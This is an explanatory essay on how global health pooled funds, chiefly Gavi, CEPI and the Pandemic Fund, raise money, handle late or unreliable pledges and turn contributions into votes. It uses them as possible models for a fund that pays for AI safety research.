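# CEPI and global health pooled funds as models for funding AI safety research

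## What the health funds are and why they were created

A pooled fund combines money from several contributors, such as governments, foundations or companies, and a board decides how to spend it. Each contributor gives up individual control over what its money buys. Governments and foundations have used such funds in global health since 2000, at first to buy vaccines and medicines for poor countries and later also to pay for research and prepare for epidemics. The main examples are Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; Japan's Global Health Innovative Technology Fund (GHIT); the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI); and the Pandemic Fund.

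AI safety research is the scientific work on making AI systems behave as intended, measuring their dangers and limiting the harm they can do. It also has many possible funders with different interests, including governments, foundations and the companies that build the most capable systems. Which of the health funds' arrangements could it copy?

### Why pool money at all

Economists describe goods that benefit everyone, including those who did not help pay for them, as public goods. A country that detects and stops an outbreak early also protects its neighbours, but it cannot charge them for that protection. The Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) describes pandemic preparedness as a global public good that tends to lose out in budgets to more immediate needs because some of its benefits come later. The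 World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that low- and middle-income countries needed another US$31 billion a year for preparedness, about a third of which would have to come from abroad.

Suppose a vaccine programme costs US$1 billion and would be worth US$100 million to each of twenty governments. Together they would gain twice what they spend, but no single government would pay the whole bill, and each does best if the other nineteen pay while it keeps its own US$50 million share. A pooled fund does not remove that temptation, since governments contribute by choice, but it can make contributing first less risky. Under the Pandemic Fund's rules, for instance, the board could not approve any project until at least three contributors had signed agreements worth a combined US$200 million, so an early contributor knew that it would not finance the projects alone.

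CEPI's founders faced a shortage of customers for epidemic vaccines. Under its *Articles of Association* (2025), CEPI works on vaccines and some other biological products against emerging infectious diseases "for which there is market failure or no commercial market exists". Economists say a market fails when buyers and sellers, left to themselves, do not produce something whose benefits exceed its cost. Public goods are one cause of this. Epidemic vaccines are also commercially unattractive to companies. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* explains that the world may never need the vaccine, the market is small in any case, and the countries that want doses during an outbreak may be unable to pay up front.

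*Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015) put the capital needed for one new vaccine, including factories, at US$500 million to US$1 billion or more. It also noted that only about 7% of projects that reach preclinical development (laboratory and animal work) end in a licensed vaccine. Only four large manufacturers still concentrated on vaccine development at the time, and they favoured products with big markets. A pooled fund can back several candidates for the same disease and spread the cost of failures across all its contributors.

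Gavi and the Global Fund address a different shortage of buyers. Rich countries were already buying childhood vaccines and HIV medicines, but poor countries could not afford them.

### How the five funds came about

Gavi began in 2000 as the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunization, to get existing childhood vaccines to the poorest countries. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was its main early backer. The Global Fund followed in 2002, after the United Nations and the G8 governments had called for a common fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. According to figures collected by Plotkin and colleagues, the Global Fund had paid out US$25.8 billion and Gavi US$7.8 billion by the end of 2014. Governments supplied about 95% of the Global Fund's money and 80% of Gavi's, and private foundations supplied another 17% of Gavi's.

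GHIT, which started work in 2013, differed from earlier funds in two ways. It pays for research on drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases, and its contributors include pharmaceutical companies as well as the Japanese government and the Gates Foundation.

CEPI was created in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2013 and 2016. Science was not the main obstacle to a vaccine. Plotkin and colleagues recounted that by 2009 researchers had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys with encouraging results. But only one had reached a safety trial in healthy people before the epidemic, and its development then stopped, so there was no vaccine to deploy when the outbreak came. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues,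 2019), an account by CEPI's own staff, adds that the first field trials took a year to get going, although many of the vaccines had been in development for over a decade. Much of the interest faded once the epidemic ended. According to *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance*, expert panels deplored both the lack of a vaccine at the start and the shelving of two products, from Merck and GSK, at the end.

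Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar published their proposal in July 2015, during the epidemic. CIDRAP's *Experts propose $2 billion global vaccine fund* identifies Plotkin as a developer of the rubella vaccine, Mahmoud as a former vaccine developer at Merck and Farrar as director of the Wellcome Trust, the British medical research foundation. They wanted to fund work in the "valley of death", the stretch between good animal results and the first proof in people, where university laboratories and small biotechnology firms run out of money. The fund would have an independent panel judge competing proposals on scientific merit, and would renew grants only as the work passed agreed milestones. It would pay for manufacture to clinical standards, phase 1 and phase 2 trials (first for safety, then for early signs of protection) and a small stockpile. It would leave the expensive phase 3 trials, the large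 tests of efficacy that normally precede a licence, to an industrial partner with government help. The fund would start with US$2 billion, half from governments and half from foundations and industry.

The plan for CEPI took shape six months later, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2016, and CEPI launched in January 2017. Bernasconi and colleagues name five founders: the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum. Their list of investors for November 2019 does not include India or the Forum. Norway heads that list with US$192 million, followed by Japan and Germany.

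CEPI kept much of the scientific design of the 2015 proposal, including the milestones and the plan to stop after phase 2 with a stockpile, but its finances differed. Its first target was US$1 billion, half of what Plotkin and colleagues had asked for. According to *Impact of Vaccines*, bringing vaccines against epidemic diseases as far as phase 2a would take at least US$2.8 billion to US$3.7 billion. The two foundations supplied a little over a quarter of the money listed in 2019, and no company appears in the list. CEPI's goals were also modest. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* reports that one goal of its first business plan was to take two or three candidates through phase 2a by 2022. The proposal had also given donors' representatives most of the votes on the board, whereas CEPI's contributors now hold four of the twelve votes.

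The Pandemic Fund, the youngest of the five, was created in response to COVID-19. The G20 governments requested it under Indonesia's presidency, and the World Bank's executive directors approved it on 30 June 2022. By early September, 19 governments and other public contributors, along with three foundations, had announced more than US$1.4 billion, almost two thirds of it from the United States and the European Commission. India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the first contributors, although they can also receive the fund's grants. The fund reported that 28 contributors had pledged nearly US$3 billion by June 2026.

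### Funds that pay for research and funds that buy

The table compares the five. Its size figures measure different things (money paid out, pledged or requested) and date from different years, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The figures for Gavi and the Global Fund are the 2014 totals from Plotkin and colleagues. The figure for CEPI is the additional investment it was seeking when it announced new pledges in September 2026 (CEPI, 2026).

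| Fund | Founded | What it pays for | Research? | Main contributors | Size | Legal form and host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | 2000 | Purchase and delivery of vaccines in lower-income countries | No | Governments, foundations | US$7.8bn paid out by end of 2014 | Swiss foundation, Geneva |
| Global Fund | 2002 | Prevention, treatment and care for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | No | Governments; small shares from foundations, companies and individuals | US$25.8bn paid out by end of 2014 | Swiss foundation, Geneva |
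| GHIT | 2013 | Drugs, vaccines and diagnostics for neglected diseases | **Yes** | Japanese government, pharmaceutical companies, foundations | Over US$100m committed at launch | Japanese non-profit association, Tokyo |
| CEPI | 2017 | Development of vaccines against epidemic diseases | **Yes** | Governments, European Commission, foundations | US$2.5bn of new money sought in 2026 | Norwegian non-profit association, Oslo |
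| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | Disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries | No | Governments, European Commission, foundations | Nearly US$3bn pledged by June 2026 | Trust fund hosted by the World Bank, Washington |

Like GHIT and CEPI, EDCTP3 is a research fund. It is the third phase of a partnership through which the European Union and a group of European and African countries pay for clinical research in sub-Saharan Africa.

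The research column matters most for the comparison with AI safety. Gavi buys vaccines that already have a licence and a price, and it can count the children who receive them. Its applicants are governments, which often pay part of the bill. Recipient countries put a record US$301 million towards Gavi-supported vaccines in 2025, according to a Gavi statement carried by allAfrica (2026). The Pandemic Fund buys systems instead of doses, but its grants also go to countries and regions, and its rules call eligible countries "co-investors".

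A research fund pays scientists and companies to develop something that does not exist yet and may never work. It has to choose among proposals that few outsiders can judge, accept a high rate of failure and settle in advance who will own a successful result. CEPI's staff say they back several candidates per disease because vaccine development is largely an empirical science and it is difficult to know beforehand which technology will succeed. That is much closer to the position of someone funding AI safety research, who cannot order a finished product. The money can also come from a different budget. WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026) reports that the Commission's latest commitment to CEPI comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

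Gavi and the Global Fund are good models for how an AI safety research fund could raise money and share power among contributors, but rather poor models for how it could choose projects.

### Who does what inside a fund

Most of these funds divide the work among a board, a secretariat, a group of expert advisers and a trustee. At the Pandemic Fund, for example, the secretariat, the fund's permanent staff, drafts a call for proposals and checks that applications are complete and follow the rules. A Technical Advisory Panel with a core of up to 20 experts assesses their technical merit and makes recommendations. The board, the fund's highest authority, decides which proposals get money. The secretariat then notifies the trustee, which holds the contributors' money. The trustee transfers the sum to an approved organisation, such as UNICEF or the Asian Development Bank, which oversees the project.

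The World Bank's role as trustee of the Pandemic Fund is limited to receiving and holding contributions, paying them out as the board decides, and reporting on the accounts. It is not responsible for reviewing the board's choices or for how recipients use the money. It plays the same role for the trust funds that support Gavi, the Global Fund and CEPI. This presumably appeals to contributors partly because they already know the Bank's accounts and procedures and do not have to examine those of a new institution first.

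CEPI has the same division of labour, with the addition of an Investors Council. Its board takes the major decisions, a chief executive runs the secretariat, and a Scientific Advisory Committee gives non-binding advice on, as CEPI describes it, matters such as which pathogens to prioritise and which developers to work with. Everyone who pays into the general fund has a place on the Investors Council. The council elects the contributors' representatives on the board and must approve any single investment above US$100 million before it can go to the board for a final decision.

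The funds' boards also differ in who sits on them. At the Pandemic Fund, countries that can receive grants hold nine of the 21 voting seats, as many as the governments that contribute. At Gavi, representatives of partner institutions and constituencies hold two thirds of the board's votes. Independent members, who have no professional tie to Gavi's work and bring skills such as auditing or investment, hold the rest. CEPI reserves no seats for the laboratories and companies it pays. That seems right for a research fund, because a company applying for a grant has an obvious interest in the outcome, whereas a government that receives vaccines is responsible for its people's health.

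A fund's legal form determines how much it can do for itself. CEPI is a separate legal entity under Norwegian law. The Pandemic Fund is a trust fund inside the World Bank, and its secretariat of Bank employees and staff on loan from WHO works under the Bank's procedures. Hosting has practical advantages. The board adopted its governance framework ten weeks after the Bank approved the fund, and the Pandemic Fund puts its operating costs at 0.45% of cumulative contributions. Hosting also limits the board's power. The board cannot amend the framework without the Bank's agreement, and its authority to approve grants ends in September 2030 unless the Bank consents to an extension. The Pandemic Fund does not have to bargain with laboratories over patents and prices, because it works through development banks and UN agencies that run projects under their own rules. A research fund that gives money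 directly to companies needs its own contracts and lawyers, or a host willing to supply them.

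## How money enters a fund and what makes it unreliable

A research fund that signs contracts with laboratories has to know how much money it will receive and when. This is usually hard to predict, because contributors announce sums years ahead, sign agreements later and pay in instalments, and a change of government can interrupt the process at any point.

### From the request to the signed agreement

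A fund opens a fundraising round with an investment case, which sets out what the fund would do with a given sum over the next few years. Gavi asked for US$11.9 billion for 2026–2030. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, told contributors that full funding would let it protect 500 million children and save over eight million lives, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*.

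The Pandemic Fund based its appeal on the other money that its grants attract. Its *Investment Case 2025-2027* (2024) put the figure at six dollars for every dollar granted. The fund's *For a Resilient World* reported that by June 2026 the figure had passed seven, with US$1.4 billion in grants having attracted US$10.1 billion, of which US$4.0 billion came from the budgets of the countries concerned. These ratios do not show how much of the money is additional, because a government can list as co-financing the cost of a laboratory it was going to build anyway.

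When CEPI asks for money, it cites estimates that future pandemics could cost the world more than US$700 billion a year on average, because it has no count of vaccinated children to offer. These estimates show how large the problem is, but not how much of the loss CEPI's research would prevent. A fund for AI safety research would have the same difficulty.

The investment case leads up to a replenishment, a campaign in which the fund asks all its contributors for several years' money at once, usually ending in a summit. The European Union and the Gates Foundation co-hosted Gavi's latest summit in Brussels in June 2025. IT-Online reported that 55 donor and recipient countries attended and that ten heads of state or government were present. Donors find it awkward to attend such a public event without a pledge. A single round also lets the fund plan five years ahead, but its income for those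 years depends on the state of government budgets at the time of the summit. Gavi's previous round took place in June 2020, in the first months of COVID-19, and beat its target with a record US$8.8 billion, as Worley (2020) reported in *Gavi smashes replenishment target at virtual summit*. In 2025, Gavi fell well short of a higher target.

The pledges governments announce at a summit are not binding. The binding document is the contribution agreement, which the government and the fund negotiate and sign afterwards. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026), a paper for its July 2026 board meeting, explains some of the delays. Several governments wanted to pledge at the summit but had to wait for an election or a parliamentary timetable, and others committed for less than the full five years. The paper reported 29 signed agreements and amendments worth US$2.7 billion, about 35% of the expected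 total. Gillsater (2026), in *Resource Mobilisation Update*, the slides for the same meeting, put the figure at over 63%, or more than US$4.9 billion. Even on the higher count, signed agreements did not yet cover more than a third of the pledged money a year after the summit and six months into the period it was supposed to finance.

### From the agreement to the project

After signing an agreement, a contributor pays in instalments on agreed dates. CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) requires a contributor that wants a place on the council to schedule its first payment for no later than three months after the agreement takes effect.

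The fund then has to decide how much of the expected money it can promise to others. Gavi separates "qualifying resources", which are firm enough to commit, from money it only forecasts. According to Gavi's *Financial update, including forecast* (2026), it planned to spend US$10.2 billion between 2026 and 2030, but only US$9.3 billion of its resources qualified by July 2026. The secretariat may commit only the qualifying part, and only as its cash-flow forecasts allow. The secretariat estimated that up to US$0.9 billion might never become firm and up to US$500 million might arrive late. Exchange-rate changes could add or remove another US$75 million, because many governments pledge in their own currencies.

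The rule protects countries from promises that Gavi cannot keep, but it also means they feel a shortfall before any contributor has formally defaulted. In early 2026 countries asked for up to US$880 million more for vaccines than Gavi had budgeted. Gavi and its partners checked the requests against standard estimates of population, coverage and wastage. This review and other changes to the forecast brought the accepted increase down to US$333 million, and Gavi had US$222 million available to meet it.

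Unreliable income is a harder problem for a research fund than for a fund that buys vaccines, because a country can often postpone introducing a vaccine by a year, but a laboratory that runs out of money loses its staff. Paying by milestone, as CEPI does, also helps here because the fund does not have to promise the full cost of a project at the start.

### When a contributor pays late

A CEPI contributor that misses a payment date loses its full membership of the Investors Council and becomes an observer for up to six months from that date. It may send someone to the meetings, but that person cannot vote, join committees or receive the board's papers. If the contributor has not paid everything it owes by the end of the six months, it may no longer attend unless it signs a new binding commitment to the general fund.

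CEPI is similarly cautious about promises. A government that has announced a contribution but not yet signed an agreement can also attend as an observer for six months. When an existing agreement expires, the contributor has six months as an observer to sign a new one, and the other members can extend this period by a two-thirds vote. If the contributor's representative sits on CEPI's board, the representative automatically leaves the board three months after the old agreement expires unless a new one is in place.

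These rules keep decisions in the hands of those who are paying. They do little to bring in the missing money, because a government that has decided to leave global health won't mind losing its vote. The sanction is probably more useful against ordinary delays, where a ministry supports the fund but has put off the payment to deal with other business, because officials can then point to a date by which they will lose their seat.

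Gavi's experience with the United States shows that a pledge may only partly survive a change of president, and that an administration can withhold money even after Congress has approved it. In June 2024 the US government promised Gavi at least US$1.58 billion over five years. Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had since paid Gavi nothing and that the United States had lost its seat on the board. The president's budget request for 2027 also contained no money for Gavi. Congress had approved funds for 2025 and 2026, but the administration withheld them in a dispute over vaccine safety and Gavi's choice of vaccines. On 30 July 2026 The Pharma Letter's *USA to free up $600 million in withheld funding* (2026) reported that the administration was preparing to release them.

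### General and earmarked money

A contributor can pay into a fund's general budget, which the board may spend on anything within the fund's purpose, or earmark the money for a specific use. Earmarking appeals to governments because it lets a minister tell parliament exactly what the money will buy. But it may leave some of the fund's money unspent while other work is underfunded.

CEPI discourages earmarking by reserving places on its Investors Council for contributors to its general fund. Without that condition, a government could pay for a single vaccine of national interest and gain a say over the whole portfolio. The condition would matter even more for a fund with companies among its contributors, because it would prevent an AI developer from gaining a vote on a whole safety research programme by sponsoring one project that suits its products.

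A contributor could still secure its place on the council with a modest sum to the general fund and earmark everything else. All council members have equal membership rights whatever the size of their contribution, although some votes also take account of the money each has committed. To limit such earmarking, a fund could set a minimum general contribution or require a fixed share of every contribution to be free of conditions.

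Gavi holds large sums outside its core budget that its board cannot simply move to where the need is greatest. Contributors have committed US$1.2 billion to a programme that supports vaccine manufacturing in Africa and US$500 million to the First Response Fund, a reserve for health emergencies. Gavi expects to have about US$2.0 billion available for these and similar programmes between 2026 and 2030 but to spend only US$0.5 billion of it in that time, while it is short of money for routine vaccines. Much of the balance is for later use, since both programmes run beyond 2030.

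In 2026, Gavi's secretariat proposed a partial way round this. It would spend US$189 million of the manufacturing money alongside the core programme, including US$139 million on African-made doses of vaccines that Gavi already supplies. Buying those doses would free an equal amount of ordinary vaccine money for other purchases. The plan works only if African manufacturers get WHO approval and start selling their products in time, so the contribution's original purpose still limits how quickly Gavi can use it.

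The one real advantage of earmarked money is that nobody can spend it on something else first. When an outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a species of Ebola virus, began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gavi could draw US$50 million from the First Response Fund without cutting vaccine deliveries elsewhere. A research fund might want a similar reserve for urgent questions. Its board could set one aside from general money and release it later if no emergency came.

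### Spending money before it arrives

Governments often find it easier to promise money over many years than to pay it at once. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) raises money for Gavi by selling bonds backed by governments' commitments to make a series of payments. It passes money to Gavi and uses the governments' later payments to repay investors. The World Bank manages IFFIm's finances.

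According to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026), IFFIm issued a bond in April 2026 to borrow US$1 billion for five years at 4% interest. It owes investors US$20 million every six months, or US$200 million in total, and must repay the US$1 billion on 29 April 2031. Leaving fees aside, governments will therefore pay US$1.2 billion so that US$1 billion is available in 2026. Investors regarded the governments behind IFFIm as very safe. They placed orders for US$3.8 billion and accepted an interest rate only 0.158 percentage points above that on five-year US government debt.

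For vaccines, there is a good argument that having money early can be worth US$200 million. A child born in 2026 needs protection now, and for some diseases, a dose bought in 2031 would come too late. IFFIm adds that money in hand lets Gavi make long-term commitments to manufacturers, which secure supplies and lower prices. But the interest could have bought vaccines, and a government that has already committed its payments for the next decade to bondholders may have less to offer at the next replenishment.

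IFFIm has provided US$6.6 billion since 2006, about 17% of Gavi's funding over that time. It has raised more than US$11 billion from investors, presumably in part to replace older bonds as they fell due. About 5% of the money it provided, or roughly US$330 million, went to CEPI, so bonds have paid for research as well as vaccines.

However, the method now raises less money. IFFIm supplied US$3.3 billion between 2021 and 2025, almost a third of it for COVID-19 vaccines. Gavi wanted US$2.4 billion from it for 2026–2030 and now expects US$1.34 billion. IFFIm had about US$775 million left from older commitments, and six governments promised around US$800 million more, but it has to keep part of its capacity as a buffer against risk.

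Gavi can also borrow from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's public lender, against ordinary contribution agreements. Gavi's *Amendment and utilisation of the European Investment Bank (EIB) Frontloading Facility* (2026) reports that it borrowed €600 million this way in 2022, when it needed cash for its COVID-19 work before contributors had paid, and later repaid the loan in full. The credit line has since grown to €1 billion. allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reported that in July 2026 the board approved extending the credit line to the end of the year and allowed Gavi to draw up to €500 million.

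Borrowing from the EIB is fairly cheap. The indicative rate for a three-year loan in April 2026 was about 2.53%, according to Gavi's *Summary of key terms* (2026), so borrowing €500 million would cost about €12.6 million a year in interest if rates stayed the same. The EIB takes the pledged donations as security. Gavi's *Implications and anticipated impacts* (2026) describes the credit line as the organisation's only current way to bring forward direct grants.

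Both arrangements can cover money that arrives late but cannot replace money that never arrives, because IFFIm and the EIB lend against commitments that governments have already made. A loan could therefore cover the US$500 million that Gavi fears may arrive late, but not the US$0.9 billion that may never become firm commitments. If Gavi borrowed against that US$0.9 billion and the commitments never came, it would have a debt that no donor had agreed to repay.

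### What the latest rounds raised

The summit in Brussels raised US$9 billion for Gavi, about three quarters of its US$11.9 billion target. A month later, Gavi's board cut the spending plan to US$10 billion. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* shows that the US$9 billion combines several kinds of money.

| Where the US$10 billion should come from | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Older IFFIm commitments, money left over from 2021–2025, investment income | 1.6 |
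| Money moved from an earlier pool for pandemic vaccines | 1.6 |
| New direct contributions and new IFFIm commitments | 5.8 |
| Pledges that still await final confirmation | 0.3 |
| Possible further pledges and transfers | 0.7 |

New commitments therefore cover a little under half of the original US$11.9 billion plan. The transferred pandemic money is real, and contributors had to agree to its new use, but they had already promised it once. Donor Tracker likewise argues that the amount of new money is probably less than the US$9 billion Gavi reports.

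Gavi (2026) announced in July that it still intended to reach 500 million children and prevent eight to nine million deaths, the same goals it had set for a budget US$1.9 billion larger. It expects recipient countries to contribute about US$4 billion of their own, which may partly explain why the goals have not changed. If that is not the full explanation, either the first budget was larger than the goals required or the goals are now optimistic, and contributors would want to know which when they read the next investment case.

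CEPI is in the middle of its funding round for CEPI 3.0, its plan for 2027–2031. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* puts the plan's cost at US$3.6 billion, close to the US$3.5 billion CEPI sought for the previous five years. In February 2026 it had US$1.1 billion in hand, made up of early pledges from Germany and money carried over from foundations, including Gates and Wellcome, for some of its existing vaccine programmes. It still had at least US$2.5 billion to raise.

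In May the European Commission committed up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, WAM reported. Some of that money therefore belongs to the plan that is now ending. In September Norway pledged one billion kroner (US$106 million) and the United Kingdom pledged up to £100 million (US$134 million). Ethiopia also promised to continue its support, but CEPI gave no separate figure for it. These commitments total a little over US$300 million, about an eighth of what CEPI still needed, with just over three months left before the new plan begins. The total could turn out lower because the British and European sums are upper limits.

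The Pandemic Fund falls furthest short of the need it was created to meet. The estimate behind its creation implied that poorer countries needed about US$10.5 billion a year from abroad for pandemic preparedness. The nearly US$3 billion pledged since 2022 comes to less than US$0.75 billion a year, around 7% of that amount. The international co-financing that accompanies its grants narrows the gap only if the grants attracted it. Growth has come mostly from existing supporters. In the two years after mid-2024, the fund's total rose from US$2 billion to nearly US$3 billion, while the number of contributors rose from 27 to 28.

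### Dependence on a few contributors

A fund can have dozens of contributors and still rely on a few. Together, the Gates Foundation's pledge of US$1.6 billion and the United States' promise of at least US$1.58 billion would have paid for more than a quarter of Gavi's original plan. Gavi puts the gap between its original and reduced plans at US$1.9 billion, and the American promise equals more than four fifths of that. The United States was preparing to release US$600 million, which would close just under a third of the gap if all of it counted towards 2026–2030.

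The Gates Foundation has been a steadier contributor. Gavi reports that the foundation gave US$1.55 billion for 2016–2020 and over US$1.8 billion for 2021–2025, plus US$234 million for COVID-19 vaccines. Its latest pledge is somewhat lower than the previous one, but it does not depend on elections or annual legislative votes. Relying on a foundation carries a different risk, because its trustees can change priorities without persuading anyone else.

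According to IFFIm's accounts, three governments provide 70% of the US$775 million it carried forward from older commitments: the United Kingdom (US$328 million, or 42% of the total), Norway (US$124 million) and Italy (US$89 million). The United Kingdom also made the largest of the new commitments, £300 million.

CEPI's funding also seems concentrated. The US$1.1 billion it held in early 2026, mostly from foundations and Germany, makes up more than three quarters of the money it had identified for the new plan by late September. That share will fall if other governments join, but for now CEPI's ability to start work in January depends largely on contributors that decided early. This is an argument for persuading two or three large contributors to commit before a public campaign begins, even if the fund then depends on them for a while.

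Gavi has tried to widen its donor base. In the latest round, seven governments, including Indonesia, Singapore and Morocco, pledged to its core programme for the first time, and the Central African Republic, Rwanda and Uganda, which receive its support, also contributed. But new donors do not necessarily reduce the funding risk by much. Gillsater put Europe's commitments at US$4.3 billion, nearly half of everything Gavi had mobilised, and European governments tend to face the same budget pressures at the same time. A new fund might be more secure with a foundation, an Asian government and a European government as donors than with three European governments giving the same total.

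## How contributions turn into votes

Contributors to the health funds have a much smaller share of the votes than of the funding. The United States and the European Commission made about two thirds of the Pandemic Fund's first pledges by value and received two of its 21 votes. CEPI's investors supply almost all of its money but elect only a third of its board. Large contributors can always threaten to stop paying, and several of the funds' rules also let them block proposals they could not pass alone.

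### CEPI's board

CEPI's board has 12 voting members. Three represent governments or international organisations that invest in CEPI, one represents foundations and other non-profit investors, and eight are independent. Under CEPI's articles, each member has one vote, an ordinary decision needs a majority of the members attending, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie.

With all 12 members present, a proposal needs seven votes, or six if the chair is among those in favour. The four investors therefore need the support of three independent members, or two if one of them is the chair. The eight independents can pass an ordinary proposal even if all four investors oppose it.

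If all four investors but only three of the eight independents attended a meeting, the investors could carry an ordinary decision by themselves. Seven members are enough for a valid meeting, and four are a majority of seven. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, because five independents would have to be absent. It also could not happen when the board decides in writing or meets entirely remotely, since CEPI then requires a majority of all 12 members. A fund that wanted to rule it out could require a minimum number of independents at every meeting.

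Some decisions need the votes of three quarters of all 12 board members, which is nine votes. These include borrowing money, using assets as security, starting or settling a lawsuit, choosing the auditor, removing a board member for serious misconduct, merging with another organisation and dissolving CEPI. The eight independents cannot reach nine votes without at least one investor, so the four investors can block any of these decisions if none of them votes in favour. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, because the rule counts all members, including those who are absent.

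Giving contributors a veto over loans and mergers seems sensible because these could put their money at risk in ways they never agreed to, whereas the choice between two vaccine candidates is mostly a scientific question. The veto on debt also means that CEPI could not borrow against future contributions, as Gavi does from the European Investment Bank, unless at least one investor on the board agreed.

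Investors have little control over who the independent members are, because the board elects them and investors hold only four of its 12 votes. An independent member usually starts with a two-year term and can then serve two four-year terms, for ten years in total. An investor's representative serves three years and can be re-elected once. Over time, the independent members are therefore likely to know the organisation better than the investors' representatives do.

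Under CEPI's rules for the Investors Council, candidates for the four investor seats should be willing to serve without formally representing the council, and the articles require every board member to exercise independent judgement. Governments and foundations hold separate elections for their seats. The foundations share one seat, so they have to take turns. CEPI reported that an executive from the Gates Foundation had succeeded Alex Pym of Wellcome, who had held the seat for two years.

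### Which body approves an investment

The size of an investment determines who has to approve it. The Executive and Investment Committee can approve investments of up to US$50 million. It usually has at least four members from the board, including the board's chair, and needs three of them present to decide. The committee meets once a month, according to CEPI's March 2026 terms of reference. The October 2018 version, published in CEPI (2023), set the committee's limit at US$25 million.

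Investments of more than US$50 million go to the full board. The Investors Council votes only on those above US$100 million, so contributors as a group have a direct say only on the largest projects. In theory, CEPI could spend the whole US$3.6 billion of its 2027–2031 plan in 36 awards of US$100 million each without a council vote.

The threshold also applies to each proposal separately. Under the current article, two US$60 million proposals for successive stages of the same vaccine would apparently both avoid the council's review, although together they exceed the limit. This could matter because CEPI pays for much of its work in stages. Counting all awards to a project together would give contributors more control, but it would also involve the council just when a successful project needs its next payment quickly.

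Small committees make sense for a fund that may have to respond to an outbreak within days, but they also concentrate power. A meeting of three board members can commit US$50 million, more than most of the Pandemic Fund's founding contributors each pledged. The Pandemic Fund keeps such decisions with its full board. Its three standing committees only give advice unless the board expressly delegates a decision to them (The Pandemic Fund, 2025).

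### The double majority

Each member of CEPI's Investors Council has one vote, but a large investment needs support from more than half of the votes and from members who together account for more than half of the council's financial commitments. This rule is in the terms of reference from December 2022, and CEPI does not appear to have published a later version.

The terms define the first majority in two different ways. The main text requires a majority of the votes of the council's members, while the annex requires a majority of the valid votes cast, with at least half of the members voting. Suppose the council has 30 members and only 15 vote. Under the annex, eight votes would be enough to pass a proposal. If the main text means a majority of all members, it would need 16. Contributors probably wouldn't notice the difference until a close vote, when they would be least likely to agree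 on what the rule meant.

The majority of money is less open to dispute because it is measured against the commitments of the whole council. An investor that abstains does not count among the valid votes, but its money still counts towards the total, so a very large contributor can stop a proposal by not voting.

CEPI also gives recent contributions more weight than old ones. It counts contributions for the current strategic period in full and those for earlier periods at half their value. An investor that gave 300 in the last period and 100 in the current one has a weight of 150 + 100 = 250. A newcomer that gives 250 in the current period has the same weight, although it has paid 150 less overall. The rule still rewards past contributions, but an early contributor must keep giving to keep its weight. When the next period begins in 2027, contributions for 2022–2026 will lose half their weight.

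### How much power money buys

In an invented council, five investors have contributed 400, 200, 100, 50 and 50, all in the current period. The total is 800, so a majority of the money means more than 400. The largest investor contributed exactly half, so it cannot pass anything alone, and the other four together cannot pass anything without it.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power by counting how often each voter is decisive. A voter is decisive in a combination of voters that would pass a proposal if the proposal would fail when that voter switched to no. A voter's power is its share of all voters' decisive cases.

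If the council counted only money, a proposal would pass whenever the largest investor and at least one of the four others supported it. The largest investor is decisive in all 15 such combinations. Each of the others is decisive in only one, where it is the largest investor's sole partner. That makes 15 + 4 = 19 decisive votes, so the largest investor has 15/19 of the power and each of the others has 1/19.

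Under the double majority, a proposal also needs three of the five votes, so the largest investor now needs at least two partners. There are 11 such combinations (six with two partners, four with three and one with all four), and the largest investor is decisive in every one. Each of the other members is decisive only in the three combinations where it is one of exactly two partners, which adds up to 12 across the four of them. The largest investor therefore has 11/23 of the power and the others have 3/23 each. If a simple majority of members decided, each would have 1/5.

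| Contribution | Share of money | Power, money only | Power, double majority | Power, one member, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 15/19 (79%) | 11/23 (48%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| 200 | 25% | 1/19 (5%) | 3/23 (13%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| 100 | 12.5% | 1/19 (5%) | 3/23 (13%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| 50 | 6.25% | 1/19 (5%) | 3/23 (13%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| 50 | 6.25% | 1/19 (5%) | 3/23 (13%) | 1/5 (20%) |

In this example, the double majority brings the largest investor's power close to its share of the money, while voting by money alone would give it far more power. The smaller investors gain power because any three of them can now block a proposal, even the three smallest, which contributed only a quarter of the money. However, the investor that gave 200 has no more formal power over large projects than those that gave 50.

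Under the double majority, the largest investor keeps its veto only while its contribution counts for at least half of the total. Suppose that 200 of its 400 came from the previous period. CEPI would count its contribution as 300, and the total would fall to 700. The other four would hold 400, more than half, and could approve an investment over its objection if they all agreed. Its power would fall from 11/23 (48%) to 10/26 (38%). To keep its veto, a contributor therefore has to keep paying at a similar rate.

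The index is based only on the voting rule. It treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, but European governments, for instance, may often vote alike. Two investors that always vote together have more power than the index gives them separately. It also leaves out the board, which makes the final decision on every investment the council approves and can reject it.

### Electing representatives and changing the rules

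CEPI uses the same double majority to fill the investors' seats on its board. If two candidates each win one of the two majorities, CEPI holds a second round and averages each candidate's share of the votes with the share of money behind those votes. The candidate with the higher average wins.

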